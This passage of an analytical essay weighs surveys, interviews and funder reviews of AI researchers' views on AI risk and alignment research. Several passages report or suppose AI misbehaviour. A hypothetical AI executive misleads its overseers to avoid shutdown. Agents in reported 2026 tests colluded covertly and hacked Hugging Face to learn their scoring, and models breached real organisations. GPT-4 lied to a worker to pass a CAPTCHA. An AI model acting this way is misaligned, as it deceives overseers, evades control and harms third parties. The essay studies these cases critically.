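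Two of the replies to critics are also in tension. Grace relies on respondents who had barely thought about machines smarter than humans to show that activists did not drive the results. Their answers are good evidence of what ordinary AI researchers say when asked, but weak evidence about the danger itself, because someone who cannot remember considering a question has probably not learned much about the answer. The opinions of hundreds of such people also may not be independent, since many will have read the same news.

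AI Impacts gives two reasons for collecting the guesses anyway. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated ones policymakers would otherwise use. She still treats the numbers as rough estimates and would prefer more thorough analysis to policies based on the exact figures.

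An established scientist who dismisses AI safety by saying that the real experts do not take it seriously is making a factual claim about those experts, and a survey is the right way to test it. Surveys contradict the claim, even after a generous allowance for bias. The scientist could accept this and still argue that the experts are mistaken, which a survey of their opinions cannot disprove.

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the 2024 survey also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less in the venues from which the survey drew its sample. These researchers might be among the people who know most. Respondents answered in December 2024, so their answers cannot reflect anything AI systems have done since.

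### More research of what kind

The 72% who wanted more safety research in 2024 had different kinds of research in mind. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making it easier to spread false information, and 77% in large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Fewer, 46%, said the same of powerful AI systems with badly set goals, the danger at the centre of the dispute over alignment. Someone worried mainly about faked videos could use "safety research" to mean work on detecting them.

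Portfolio also describes the survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, since a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still mention misinformation first because it is already happening. But the 3% figure does suggest that many respondents consider extinction seriously only when somebody raises it.

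Support for safety research is also a poor guide to a respondent's other opinions. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from machines able to do every task were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 what pace of AI development would make people most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Since 72% wanted more safety research, at least some of them must also have wanted faster progress, or at least no slowdown.

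Supporting more safety research does not mean endorsing any particular research agenda. AI Impacts did not ask respondents to read safety papers or to choose between topics such as interpretability and the theory of the shut-down button. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts asked how convincing they found specific arguments, and another group had 53 specialists rank safety topics. A funder choosing between two proposals will learn more from studies like these than from general support for more research.

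A general vote for safety research is even weaker evidence of what respondents would do themselves. In 2022, 69% wanted society to prioritize safety research more, but only 27% thought it was more valuable to work on Russell's problem than on other problems in AI. Even among that 27%, a computer vision specialist might think someone else was better suited to the work. A respondent who wants more safety research but is content with her own subject would naturally conclude that other people should do it.

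## Interviews and reading tests with machine learning researchers

When a survey shows that researchers want somebody else to do more safety research, an interviewer can ask them why. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and discusses the results in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (2022). In paid calls of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented some reasons to worry about advanced AI and asked for the researchers' opinions of them.

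Five interviewees came by recommendation. *Interviews*, the project's web page, describes the other 92 as a random selection from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, but only the invitations were random. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, and that those who did tended to be sociable people who liked talking about their work, wanted to help or wanted the money. The invitation did not mention AI safety, so people should not have replied just because they had strong opinions about it.

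The interviewees' median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students, while 15 were assistant, associate or full professors. The interviews are therefore better evidence about the people who write conference papers than about the senior scientists who supervise them.

### Two arguments and the replies to them

Gates presented the alignment and instrumental convergence arguments to each researcher through the example of an imaginary AI chief executive. Its owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether this was dangerous. Later in the example, the AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If it needs their approval and they read only a one-page memo, it can get that approval by leaving things out. Gates asked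 whether such systems would have a dangerous incentive to avoid being shut off or restricted.

At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 95 researchers who responded called the alignment argument valid, and 55 of 91 said the same of the shut-down argument. These figures are on the high side because they include everyone who accepted an argument even once. Fifty-eight researchers also called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have called it both valid and invalid within the hour. Many of them seem to have been forming an opinion as they talked, which would not have been visible in a questionnaire. The counts also depend on how a helper who had not conducted the interviews labelled passages in the transcripts. Gates and Maheen Shermohammed, who analysed the data, concede that this labelling was rather haphazard and that Gates did not check all of it.

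Researchers commonly objected to the alignment argument by saying that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work. Others expected tests to catch a fault before release, thought designers would not choose such a bad objective, or said that alignment need not be perfect. Some pointed out that people have alignment problems too. Researchers mostly answered the shut-down argument by saying that designers would choose a different objective or that people, perhaps helped by other AIs, would oversee the system.

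To make several of these objections, a researcher has to accept that there is a problem. Someone who expects engineers to solve alignment as they go along accepts that it needs solving, and doubts only that it needs its own field. The comparison with people works only if a badly aligned machine can do no more damage than a badly aligned person. Another 17 researchers thought that people misusing AI was the bigger problem, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. A researcher could hold either opinion and still accept both arguments.

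One researcher based an objection on GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, which had learned from text by a vast number of people and could write in many of their voices. The researcher asked how much its other personalities would get in the way if one of them wanted to kill everyone. This objection described GPT-3 fairly. An online commentator replied with a forecast about systems that did not exist yet, predicting that developers would train an AI executive to be coherent because an incoherent one would be bad at the job.

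At some point, 73 of the 97 researchers said that people would eventually build AI able to do roughly every current human job. Gates found that this belief was close to a prerequisite for worrying about the risks. Some researchers gave conflicting answers, as nine of the 30 who said at some point that such AI would never arrive also gave a date for its arrival.

### Who would work on the problem

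Of the 55 researchers with a recorded answer on whether they would work on alignment, 13 (24%) were potentially interested and three said they were already doing so. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought advanced AI would never come, to avoid annoying them, and asked more often in later interviews. If none of the other 42 interviewees would have been interested, the share among all 97 would be 13%.

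Nearly all of the 13 researchers said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who declined often said the problem was not theirs to solve, or they were not at the forefront of that kind of research. Some said they would need to see examples of these problems in current systems.

Researchers who accepted the alignment argument were about as likely to be interested in working on alignment as those who did not. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested or already doing the work, compared with 31% of those who did not. The second figure is too high, because Gates was less likely to ask impatient sceptics about their interest. Even so, the result fits the AI Impacts surveys, which found a gap between the share of respondents who called Russell's problem important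 and the share who thought it valuable to work on. Gates suspects that researchers thought they were being asked whether they had enough freedom to take on a project that was close to their own research and also counted as alignment, as they understood the word.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take some new action in their work. Advocates of AI safety can easily overstate what the 51% shows, because Gates asked whether beliefs had changed but not in which direction. A researcher who became more certain that the worries were silly could also have answered yes. About 60% of the people who had not accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had. There was also no comparison group to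 show how many researchers would have changed their beliefs over those months anyway.

It is even harder to explain why none of the 12 people who took new action had told Gates that they were interested in working on alignment. They had all either declined or given no answer. Gates mentions that a new action might be something like getting a colleague involved, which requires no change in one's own research. With numbers this small, the result may be due to chance, but a recruiter who had followed up with only the 13 interested researchers would have missed everyone who took new action.

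### Which texts researchers liked

Gates also ran a small pilot with Collin Burns to find out what such researchers like to read. They randomly selected authors from three machine learning conferences and had 28 of them rate introductory materials on AI safety. The researchers scored each item from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

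*More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, ranked first. Gates's talk about the interviews and an article by Sam Bowman, who works on language models, ranked next, followed by pieces by Stuart Russell and John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI. The researchers tended to dislike the pieces by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at a charitable funder, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In their comments, they asked for empirical evidence and for authors who did AI research, and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns concluded that researchers prefer technical texts that machine learning authors write for their colleagues. They noted that people in effective altruism, by contrast, thought highly of Cotra and Carlsmith.

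When Gates and Burns published the ranking online, a reader replied that Steinhardt's series hardly argues for the risk. Its main point is that AI systems change in kind as they grow, and it discusses the danger mostly in the last of its four posts. An essay could have won the contest without mentioning AI risk. Another reader suspected that the researchers were objecting to the claims themselves rather than their presentation. Gates agreed that the materials differed in content as well as presentation. The pilot did not measure how much each text changed anyone's mind.

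A third reader thought status explained much of the ranking, and proposed showing people the same texts under different names. Gates agreed that status probably mattered, but pointed out that the talk had done well even though Gates, who gave it, was not an AI researcher. The talk discussed alignment and existential risk throughout, so it is also the best evidence against the idea that researchers liked only the texts that avoided those subjects. However, the participants probably knew that Gates was also running the survey and had not yet paid them.

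An experiment could separate these explanations with four versions of one technical essay. Two versions would only describe how current systems fail, and the other two, at the same length, would argue that such failures could end in human extinction. Within each pair, one version would carry the name of a famous machine learning researcher and the other an unknown name. If the two people had written the essay together, the experimenters could show one name at a time without lying, as the finance journal did with Smith and Inoua. Readers would state their beliefs about the risk before and after reading, and would also rate the essay.

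If status drives the ratings, the famous name will raise them for both texts. If researchers dislike the claim itself, ratings will fall when the essay makes the claim about extinction, whoever signs it. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the experimenters would need about 280 readers for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect of either the name or the content. They would need about 1,130 to detect a half-point difference between the name's effect on one text and its effect on the other. At a 10% response rate, that means more than 11,000 invitations, which is feasible for an organisation like AI Impacts but too many for a pilot study.

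### Familiarity and scepticism

A larger study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), did assign readings at random. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and surveyed the 111 AI experts (about 10%) who responded. He chose the statements for them to rate by using a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews.

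Severin Field describes two opposing views. People with the "tool" view think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off if they misbehave and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People with the "agent" view expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

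| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
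| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Since 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they think the danger is real but smaller than headlines suggest.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Most of the AI experts did not know much about instrumental convergence. Only 21% said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Field writes that only 21% had heard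 of the term, but the true figure is higher because those who knew a little had heard of it too.

A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers about overstated risk. It does not show which came first. Scepticism could cause the unfamiliarity, because a researcher who finds talk of AI catastrophe silly has little reason to learn its vocabulary. A supervisor or friends could also give someone both the vocabulary and the concern.

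The way Field found his respondents is a further problem. He did the study on a fellowship in Cambridge that trains people in AI safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the same fellowship. The published averages fit a group of only about seven. Even so few could produce much of the correlation. A group that makes up a share *p* of the sample, and differs from everyone else by *d*₁ on one answer and *d*₂ on the other, creates a correlation of roughly

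*p*(1 − *p*) × *d*₁ × *d*₂ / (*s*₁ × *s*₂),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two answers. Safety researchers scored about 1.7 points lower than academics on whether the risks are overstated, and the standard deviation for that statement was 1.19. Suppose they made up 8% of the sample and scored 2 points higher on familiarity, which had a standard deviation of 1.3. The formula then gives −0.16, even if familiarity made no difference to anybody else.

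Gates's interviews provide a rough check, because very few interviewees were safety researchers. Interviewees who had heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments, but 30 of the 55 who called the alignment argument valid had never heard of AI alignment. Many researchers apparently find the argument reasonable the first time they hear it explained, so unfamiliarity cannot be the whole reason for scepticism.

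The reading test should have been better evidence of cause and effect, because respondents were randomly assigned a text. They read an essay by Russell, a vivid account of the near future by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning by computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, or a WIRED article on AI that did not discuss extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but Field found no significant effect, and reactions to Aschenbrenner's account were much like those to the WIRED article.

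Field takes this as a sign that people resist changing either view. If he is right, that counts against his suggestion that sceptics mainly lack information. But the test was too weak to settle this. Only 87 people got past the reading to the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, he had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if it was at least about 0.84 standard deviations, which is very large for a few minutes of reading. Reading a short passage is also a poor substitute for knowing a literature. Safety courses with more good applicants than places could run a stronger test by drawing lots for the last places and, a year later, surveying both the applicants who won a place in the draw and those who didn't.

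Some of the sceptical comments came from people who had understood the reading. One respondent objected to extrapolating a trend, remarking that if Moore's law continued for ever, transistors would eventually be smaller than the smallest meaningful length in physics. An advocate can answer that objection, but not by teaching the respondent the definition of instrumental convergence.

### One student's account of a hundred conversations

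Marius Hobbhahn took a less formal approach. He talked about AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics while he was a master's and then a doctoral student in Tübingen, and published his impressions in 2022. His count includes long discussions, invited talks and brief exchanges at posters. His account is testimony rather than measurement, because he wanted people to take the subject seriously, doesn't mention keeping systematic records, and is describing reactions to his own explanations.

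Most people were more open to the subject than he had expected, but they disliked alarmism. They were less likely to take him seriously if he began with human extinction, but were usually interested in uncontrollable systems or the difficulty of seeing inside a neural network. Doctoral students and postdocs tended to ignore a blog post but would read a paper, even one that had not been peer reviewed. This matches the comments in Gates and Burns's pilot. For a busy reader, a paper is a sign that somebody has worked to academic standards, though the format has little to do with the quality of the argument, since an author can post the same text either way.

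Hobbhahn also found that people who agreed with him rarely changed what they did. Some preferred to redescribe their existing topic as safety research, and many knew that moving into the field could damage an academic career. He eventually stopped trying to convert people and instead explained why some researchers thought the problem mattered. Suggesting a project close to their existing work helped most, and Gates's interviewees had asked for the same thing.

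In his experience, senior academics were the quickest to dismiss the problem. He offers several possible reasons, including that professors owe their status to their current subject, that they outranked him, and that they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. He adds that he spoke to only a handful of professors and that some were intrigued.

In apparent contrast, Gates found that interviewees who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index, the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. They also tended to work at higher-ranked universities, although Gates did not correct for the many comparisons in the analysis. Age made little difference. Both results could be true, because a successful 30-year-old can have a higher h-index than an older colleague, and Gates's sample contained only three full professors.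 Neither source provides much evidence about how senior scientists in general respond.

Outside computer science, the obstacle may instead be scientists' doubt that the field has any use for them. An academic who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members replied to Hobbhahn that behavioural and biological scientists were often excited to hear about aligning AI with human values, because many of them study human values. When they asked whether AI safety researchers would welcome their expertise, he had to say probably not.

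### Measuring a change of mind

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience immediately before and after a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments in a conversation with him, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

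Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%, but the average rose by only 6 percentage points because 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

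These results are weak evidence about established scientists. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. The speaker also co-wrote the study, which had no comparison group and did not test whether the change lasted until the next morning. The study is still relevant to Field's theory because, before the talk, attendees who knew more about the subject did not give significantly higher estimates than those who knew less.

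### Examples in existing systems

Some of Gates's interviewees had said they would need to see examples in current systems before they would consider alignment research, and the readers in the pilot also wanted empirical evidence. This was a reasonable request, similar to Aaronson's demand for experiments. In early 2022, advocates could point to programs that earned a high score without doing their task, but to nothing like the AI executive with its misleading memo.

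By late summer 2025, researchers could discuss more capable systems from experience. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Several described this automation as an extension of the coding tools they already had. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies, who know the newest systems better but also have a stronger incentive to believe in them.

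Comparing these 25 participants with Gates's 97 does not show that opinion had shifted. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found seven of their participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion". Ten more came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Krueger, who co-wrote the interview study, is the former Montreal student who argued with Bengio.

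In 2026, AI companies' agents broke into real organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly.

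These incidents partly meet the interviewees' request. Agents that break into a company to learn how a test is scored are pursuing a goal in a way their designers did not intend and gathering information as a means to it. The incidents also weaken the objection that tests would catch such faults before they did harm, because here the harm happened during the tests. A sceptic can fairly reply that the companies had told these systems to hack and then failed to contain them, which is a serious engineering failure but does not prove that an AI would resist being switched off.

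Gates, Field, and Kestin and Soares all collected their answers before July 2026, so their data cannot show whether the incidents changed any researcher's mind. Gates's interviewees would be good people to ask, because the transcripts record what they thought in 2022 and, for some, what evidence they said they were waiting for.

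## Outside reviews of particular safety research agendas and their publications

Some researchers Gates interviewed wanted a specific research question before they would consider working on alignment. An agenda supplies such questions and gives outsiders something to review. A logician or a machine learning researcher can check whether a problem is well posed, and whether a paper solves it, without first deciding whether AI threatens humanity. Which outsiders can do this depends on how the problem is stated.

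### Two agendas

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out a mathematical agenda called *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI's director, Soares (2016), wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that its researchers imagine designing a safe AI in theory, perhaps with a computer the size of Jupiter, and look for obstacles they would not know how to overcome even then.

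One obstacle is logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. The digit of π in position 10^100 is fixed, so the theory gives the statement "this digit is 7" a probability of either 0 or 1. Someone who cannot calculate the digit would sensibly say 1/10, and MIRI wanted rules for that kind of answer. Another obstacle is reflection. Suppose a program may replace its own code only after proving that the new version is safe. Gödel's theorems show that a consistent logical system of the usual strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the program has no simple way to trust the proofs of a successor that reasons as it does.

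*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) starts from existing machine learning practice. It asks, for example, how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase in its way, and it suggests experiments for each of its five problems. A student can build a simulated room, count the broken vases and compare two training methods. But a method could pass this test and still fail on a system much more capable than its overseers. MIRI chose problems that should arise at any level of ability, but few people could review its answers, and those who could had to follow a long argument to see why the answers might matter.

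### What 53 specialists preferred

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 technical safety topics. They invited 515 people, and 53 took part. Each respondent chose topics within their own expertise and said, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with two statements. The statement about importance was that solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The statement about tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. These are some of the results, with the number of raters in brackets:

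| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents built on language models | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.5 |
| Understanding the mechanisms of model reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.5 |
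| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.8 |

Most of the top-ranked topics involve evaluation and monitoring, while classical machine learning theory ranks near the bottom. Specialists in the field seem to share the preference for practical work that Gates and Burns found among machine learning researchers. However, a limit of $10 million and two years favours projects that can show results quickly. The threshold for severe harm is also far below extinction, so a funder who cares mainly about extinction could reasonably rank the topics differently.

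The exact ranking of the topics means little, because the average topic had only about five assessments. If one of the three people who gave the top topic a 5 for importance had given it a 3, it would have fallen to sixth place. Two of the 15 topics that O'Brien and colleagues list as most promising score below the minimum of 4 for tractability that they say they applied. They report as a sign of optimism that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one topic both important and tractable, but this is to be expected when people rate their own specialities.

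The wording of the survey's title also varies. The report uses "reliability and security", while the abstract of *Expert Survey* on the ICML website uses "safety and security" for the same research. An engineer who distrusts talk of AI safety might well read the first version and skip the second.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, had to decide how much to give MIRI. It could not rely on the usual academic signs of quality, because MIRI was outside the universities and its topics didn't fit an established subfield. So Open Philanthropy arranged its own review of five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with reflection.

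Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Two advisers and one or two outside reviewers read each of the four papers. The fifth result, on "logical induction", was still confidential, so only Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, heard about it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda as a whole.

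All four advisers who judged MIRI's approach had just co-written *Concrete Problems*, which proposed a different one. They were also among the few researchers who knew both machine learning and the arguments about AI risk, so a funder who excluded everyone with a stake in the question would have had almost no one to consult.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) collects the public reviews of three of the papers. The paper on reflection received the best reviews. It presented a working tool that lets a logical system reason about a system that reasons about another system, and so on to any chosen depth. The outside reviewer thought only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and noted that the tool had not yet been tried on an actual self-updating program. One adviser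 called the paper the most impressive MIRI work he knew of, but rated it less promising than most safety research because he expected future AIs to rely on rules of thumb instead of proofs.

The paper "Inductive Coherence" describes a procedure that takes a mathematical statement *f* and a number *n*, and returns a probability *M*(*n*, *f*). As *n* grows, these probabilities converge to limits that obey the laws of probability. An outside reviewer objected that anybody making a decision has to stop at some *n*, and suspected that there is no general way to tell how far the probability is from its limit at that point. The running time is also doubly exponential in *n*. If it were exactly 2^(2^*n*) steps, *n* = 6 would take about 18 billion billion steps. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for a practical algorithm. Existing ideals of reasoning cannot be computed at all, so he considered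 a very slow procedure to be progress.

One of the advisers had an objection that more computing power would not remove. The paper's theorem was about how good a system's reasoning eventually becomes, but the adviser wanted to know whether a system that has to act now will behave reasonably. A system with the property MIRI had proved could be completely certain of something false, as long as it would correct itself given more time. A system that misses some mathematical patterns can still be safe if it knows how uncertain it is.

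Reviewers were hardest on the third paper, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", which concerns predicting the results of longer and longer calculations when the answers arrive late. If the answer to question *n* takes *eⁿ* steps to arrive, only about log *T* answers are in by time *T*, and no algorithm can be sure of keeping up with the best available forecaster. The paper therefore assumes that one of the forecasters is already as good as possible, and proves that its algorithm will eventually match that forecaster. An outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of a central lemma but thought they were fixable. The reviewer also found it odd to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises from a shortage of it.

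Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications. But he rejected the same reviewer's suggestion that a standard method might work, because the paper contains an example designed to make that method fail. If he is right, the reviewer found a real weakness in the proof but missed part of the argument, which is easy to do when reading work from a neighbouring field. The reviewers also disagreed about how hard the result was. One thought an expert could reproduce it in a couple of weeks and write it up correctly in a month or two, while another thought any competent graduate student could derive it in a day or two.

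Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewed work, apart from the reflection paper, as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

### What MIRI predicted, and where it disagreed

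Before the reviews came in, Soares had sent Open Philanthropy his forecasts of how outside reviewers would receive the papers. He gave "Inductive Coherence" a 20% chance of a good reception, the paper on delays 8% and the reflection paper 10%. He expected comments like those MIRI had received from IJCAI, a large AI conference, where reviewers might accept that the mathematics was correct but doubt that it was difficult or had any application.

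MIRI also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If that is true, an unenthusiastic review is about equally likely in both cases, and a funder can learn very little from it. The belief would also be convenient for a weak research group. Still, the forecasts were specific enough to test. Soares had underrated how well the reflection paper would be received, and he had expected reviewers to find no serious technical flaws.

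Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, objected to judging research by its difficulty. He wrote before the reviews that techniques anybody could use in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, which most readers would think they could have invented themselves. He thought a hard proof from MIRI was more likely to mean that its researchers were still confused about the subject. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers how long it would take someone else to get the same results, so in his view it was rewarding the wrong thing. He is right that many important ideas look obvious afterwards, but so do trivial ones, and he did not offer reviewers a quick way to distinguish them.

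The main disagreement was about premises that the papers could not settle. Soares agreed with the advisers that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first very capable AIs reason. But he thought it would be much harder to make such systems safe without that understanding, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of AI comes first. A reviewer could therefore accept every theorem and still think the agenda had little value. Reviewers who found a flaw in a proof could also still want somebody to work on the problem. One outside reviewer wrote, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities," but was enthusiastic about the general area.

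### How the funder weighed the reviews

Open Philanthropy considered any grant to MIRI from nothing to $1.5 million a year defensible. With $1.5 million a year, MIRI could have hired four to six more researchers and stopped prioritizing fundraising. Open Philanthropy chose to give $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget. MIRI (2016) called it the largest grant it had ever received, though one individual donor had given more.

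Open Philanthropy based much of its case for the grant on reasons other than the papers. It thought that AI risk was an outstanding cause with few people working on it, and that MIRI had been explaining the alignment problem in detail since 2001, when hardly anyone else was. It also valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard methods. Part of the grant compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers, and Open Philanthropy took this as a reason to doubt its own low opinion of the agenda. He may have been more optimistic because he understood the problem better, but people who find a subject promising are also more likely to spend years on it.

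Open Philanthropy had reservations about how MIRI communicated as well as about its mathematical work. It believed that MIRI had often described alignment in ways that made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the subject, or afraid of being associated with MIRI. This harms the whole field, and reviewers would not discover it by evaluating individual papers.

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) describes this as by far the largest contribution MIRI had received. At $1.25 million a year, it was two and a half times the previous grant. The main reason for the grant was that a machine learning researcher gave the logical induction paper a very positive review. The researcher was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding by others in the discipline. Open Philanthropy had not previously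 found anyone with those qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

The algorithm in that paper assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical and other claims faster than a reasoner could prove them, according to MIRI's *October 2016 Newsletter* (2016). It treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements. The prices must be set so that no trader using an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the prices contradicted one another, or ignored a pattern in the digits of π, some trader could keep profiting from the mistake indefinitely. The market combines the logical consistency of "Inductive Coherence" with the sensitivity to patterns of the paper on delays. Soares had considered those two papers a single result and thought neither was very compelling alone, but the outside reviewers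 had judged them separately.

The new algorithm is still far too slow for practical use, so it did not answer the objection that such work has little to do with real systems. Open Philanthropy said it remained sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but now saw more support for the claim that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable. One well-qualified enthusiast can support that claim but cannot establish that the research would probably succeed.

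A single enthusiastic review calls for caution because it may be due to chance. Suppose a mediocre agenda has a 10% chance of exciting any given expert. If a funder consults 12 experts independently, the chance that at least one will be excited is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. The 2017 review was stronger evidence than this calculation suggests because the reviewer was assessing a new and better result, and few candidates met the funder's conditions. Even so, a funder should count the lukewarm reviews as well as the enthusiastic one.

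The most capable AI systems since 2017 have all come from deep learning, the case in which the advisers expected MIRI's agenda to help least. MIRI now works mainly on policy and public communication. Soares may still be right about the danger of building systems whose reasoning nobody understands, since today's systems largely fit that description.

### Apes and scheming machines

An agenda built on experiments gives outsiders more to check, but they can still object to the experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by the cognitive scientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means that an AI covertly pursues goals its designers did not intend.

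Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from American Sign Language, signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Admirers took this as a new word, but she may just have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to make sentences. When he studied the video recordings, he found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made, and he published that conclusion in 1979.

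Summerfield and colleagues make four main criticisms of scheming research:

- Researchers rely too much on anecdotes. In a well-known case from 2023, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight so that he would solve a test meant to keep out machines. One transcript like this does not show how often a model would behave that way, or how much the testers had helped it along.
- Many studies lack a clear hypothesis and a control condition.
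- The researchers have no agreed theory of what scheming is, so it is unclear which results would count against it.
- They describe models with words such as "pretend" and "want", which suggest more than the data support.

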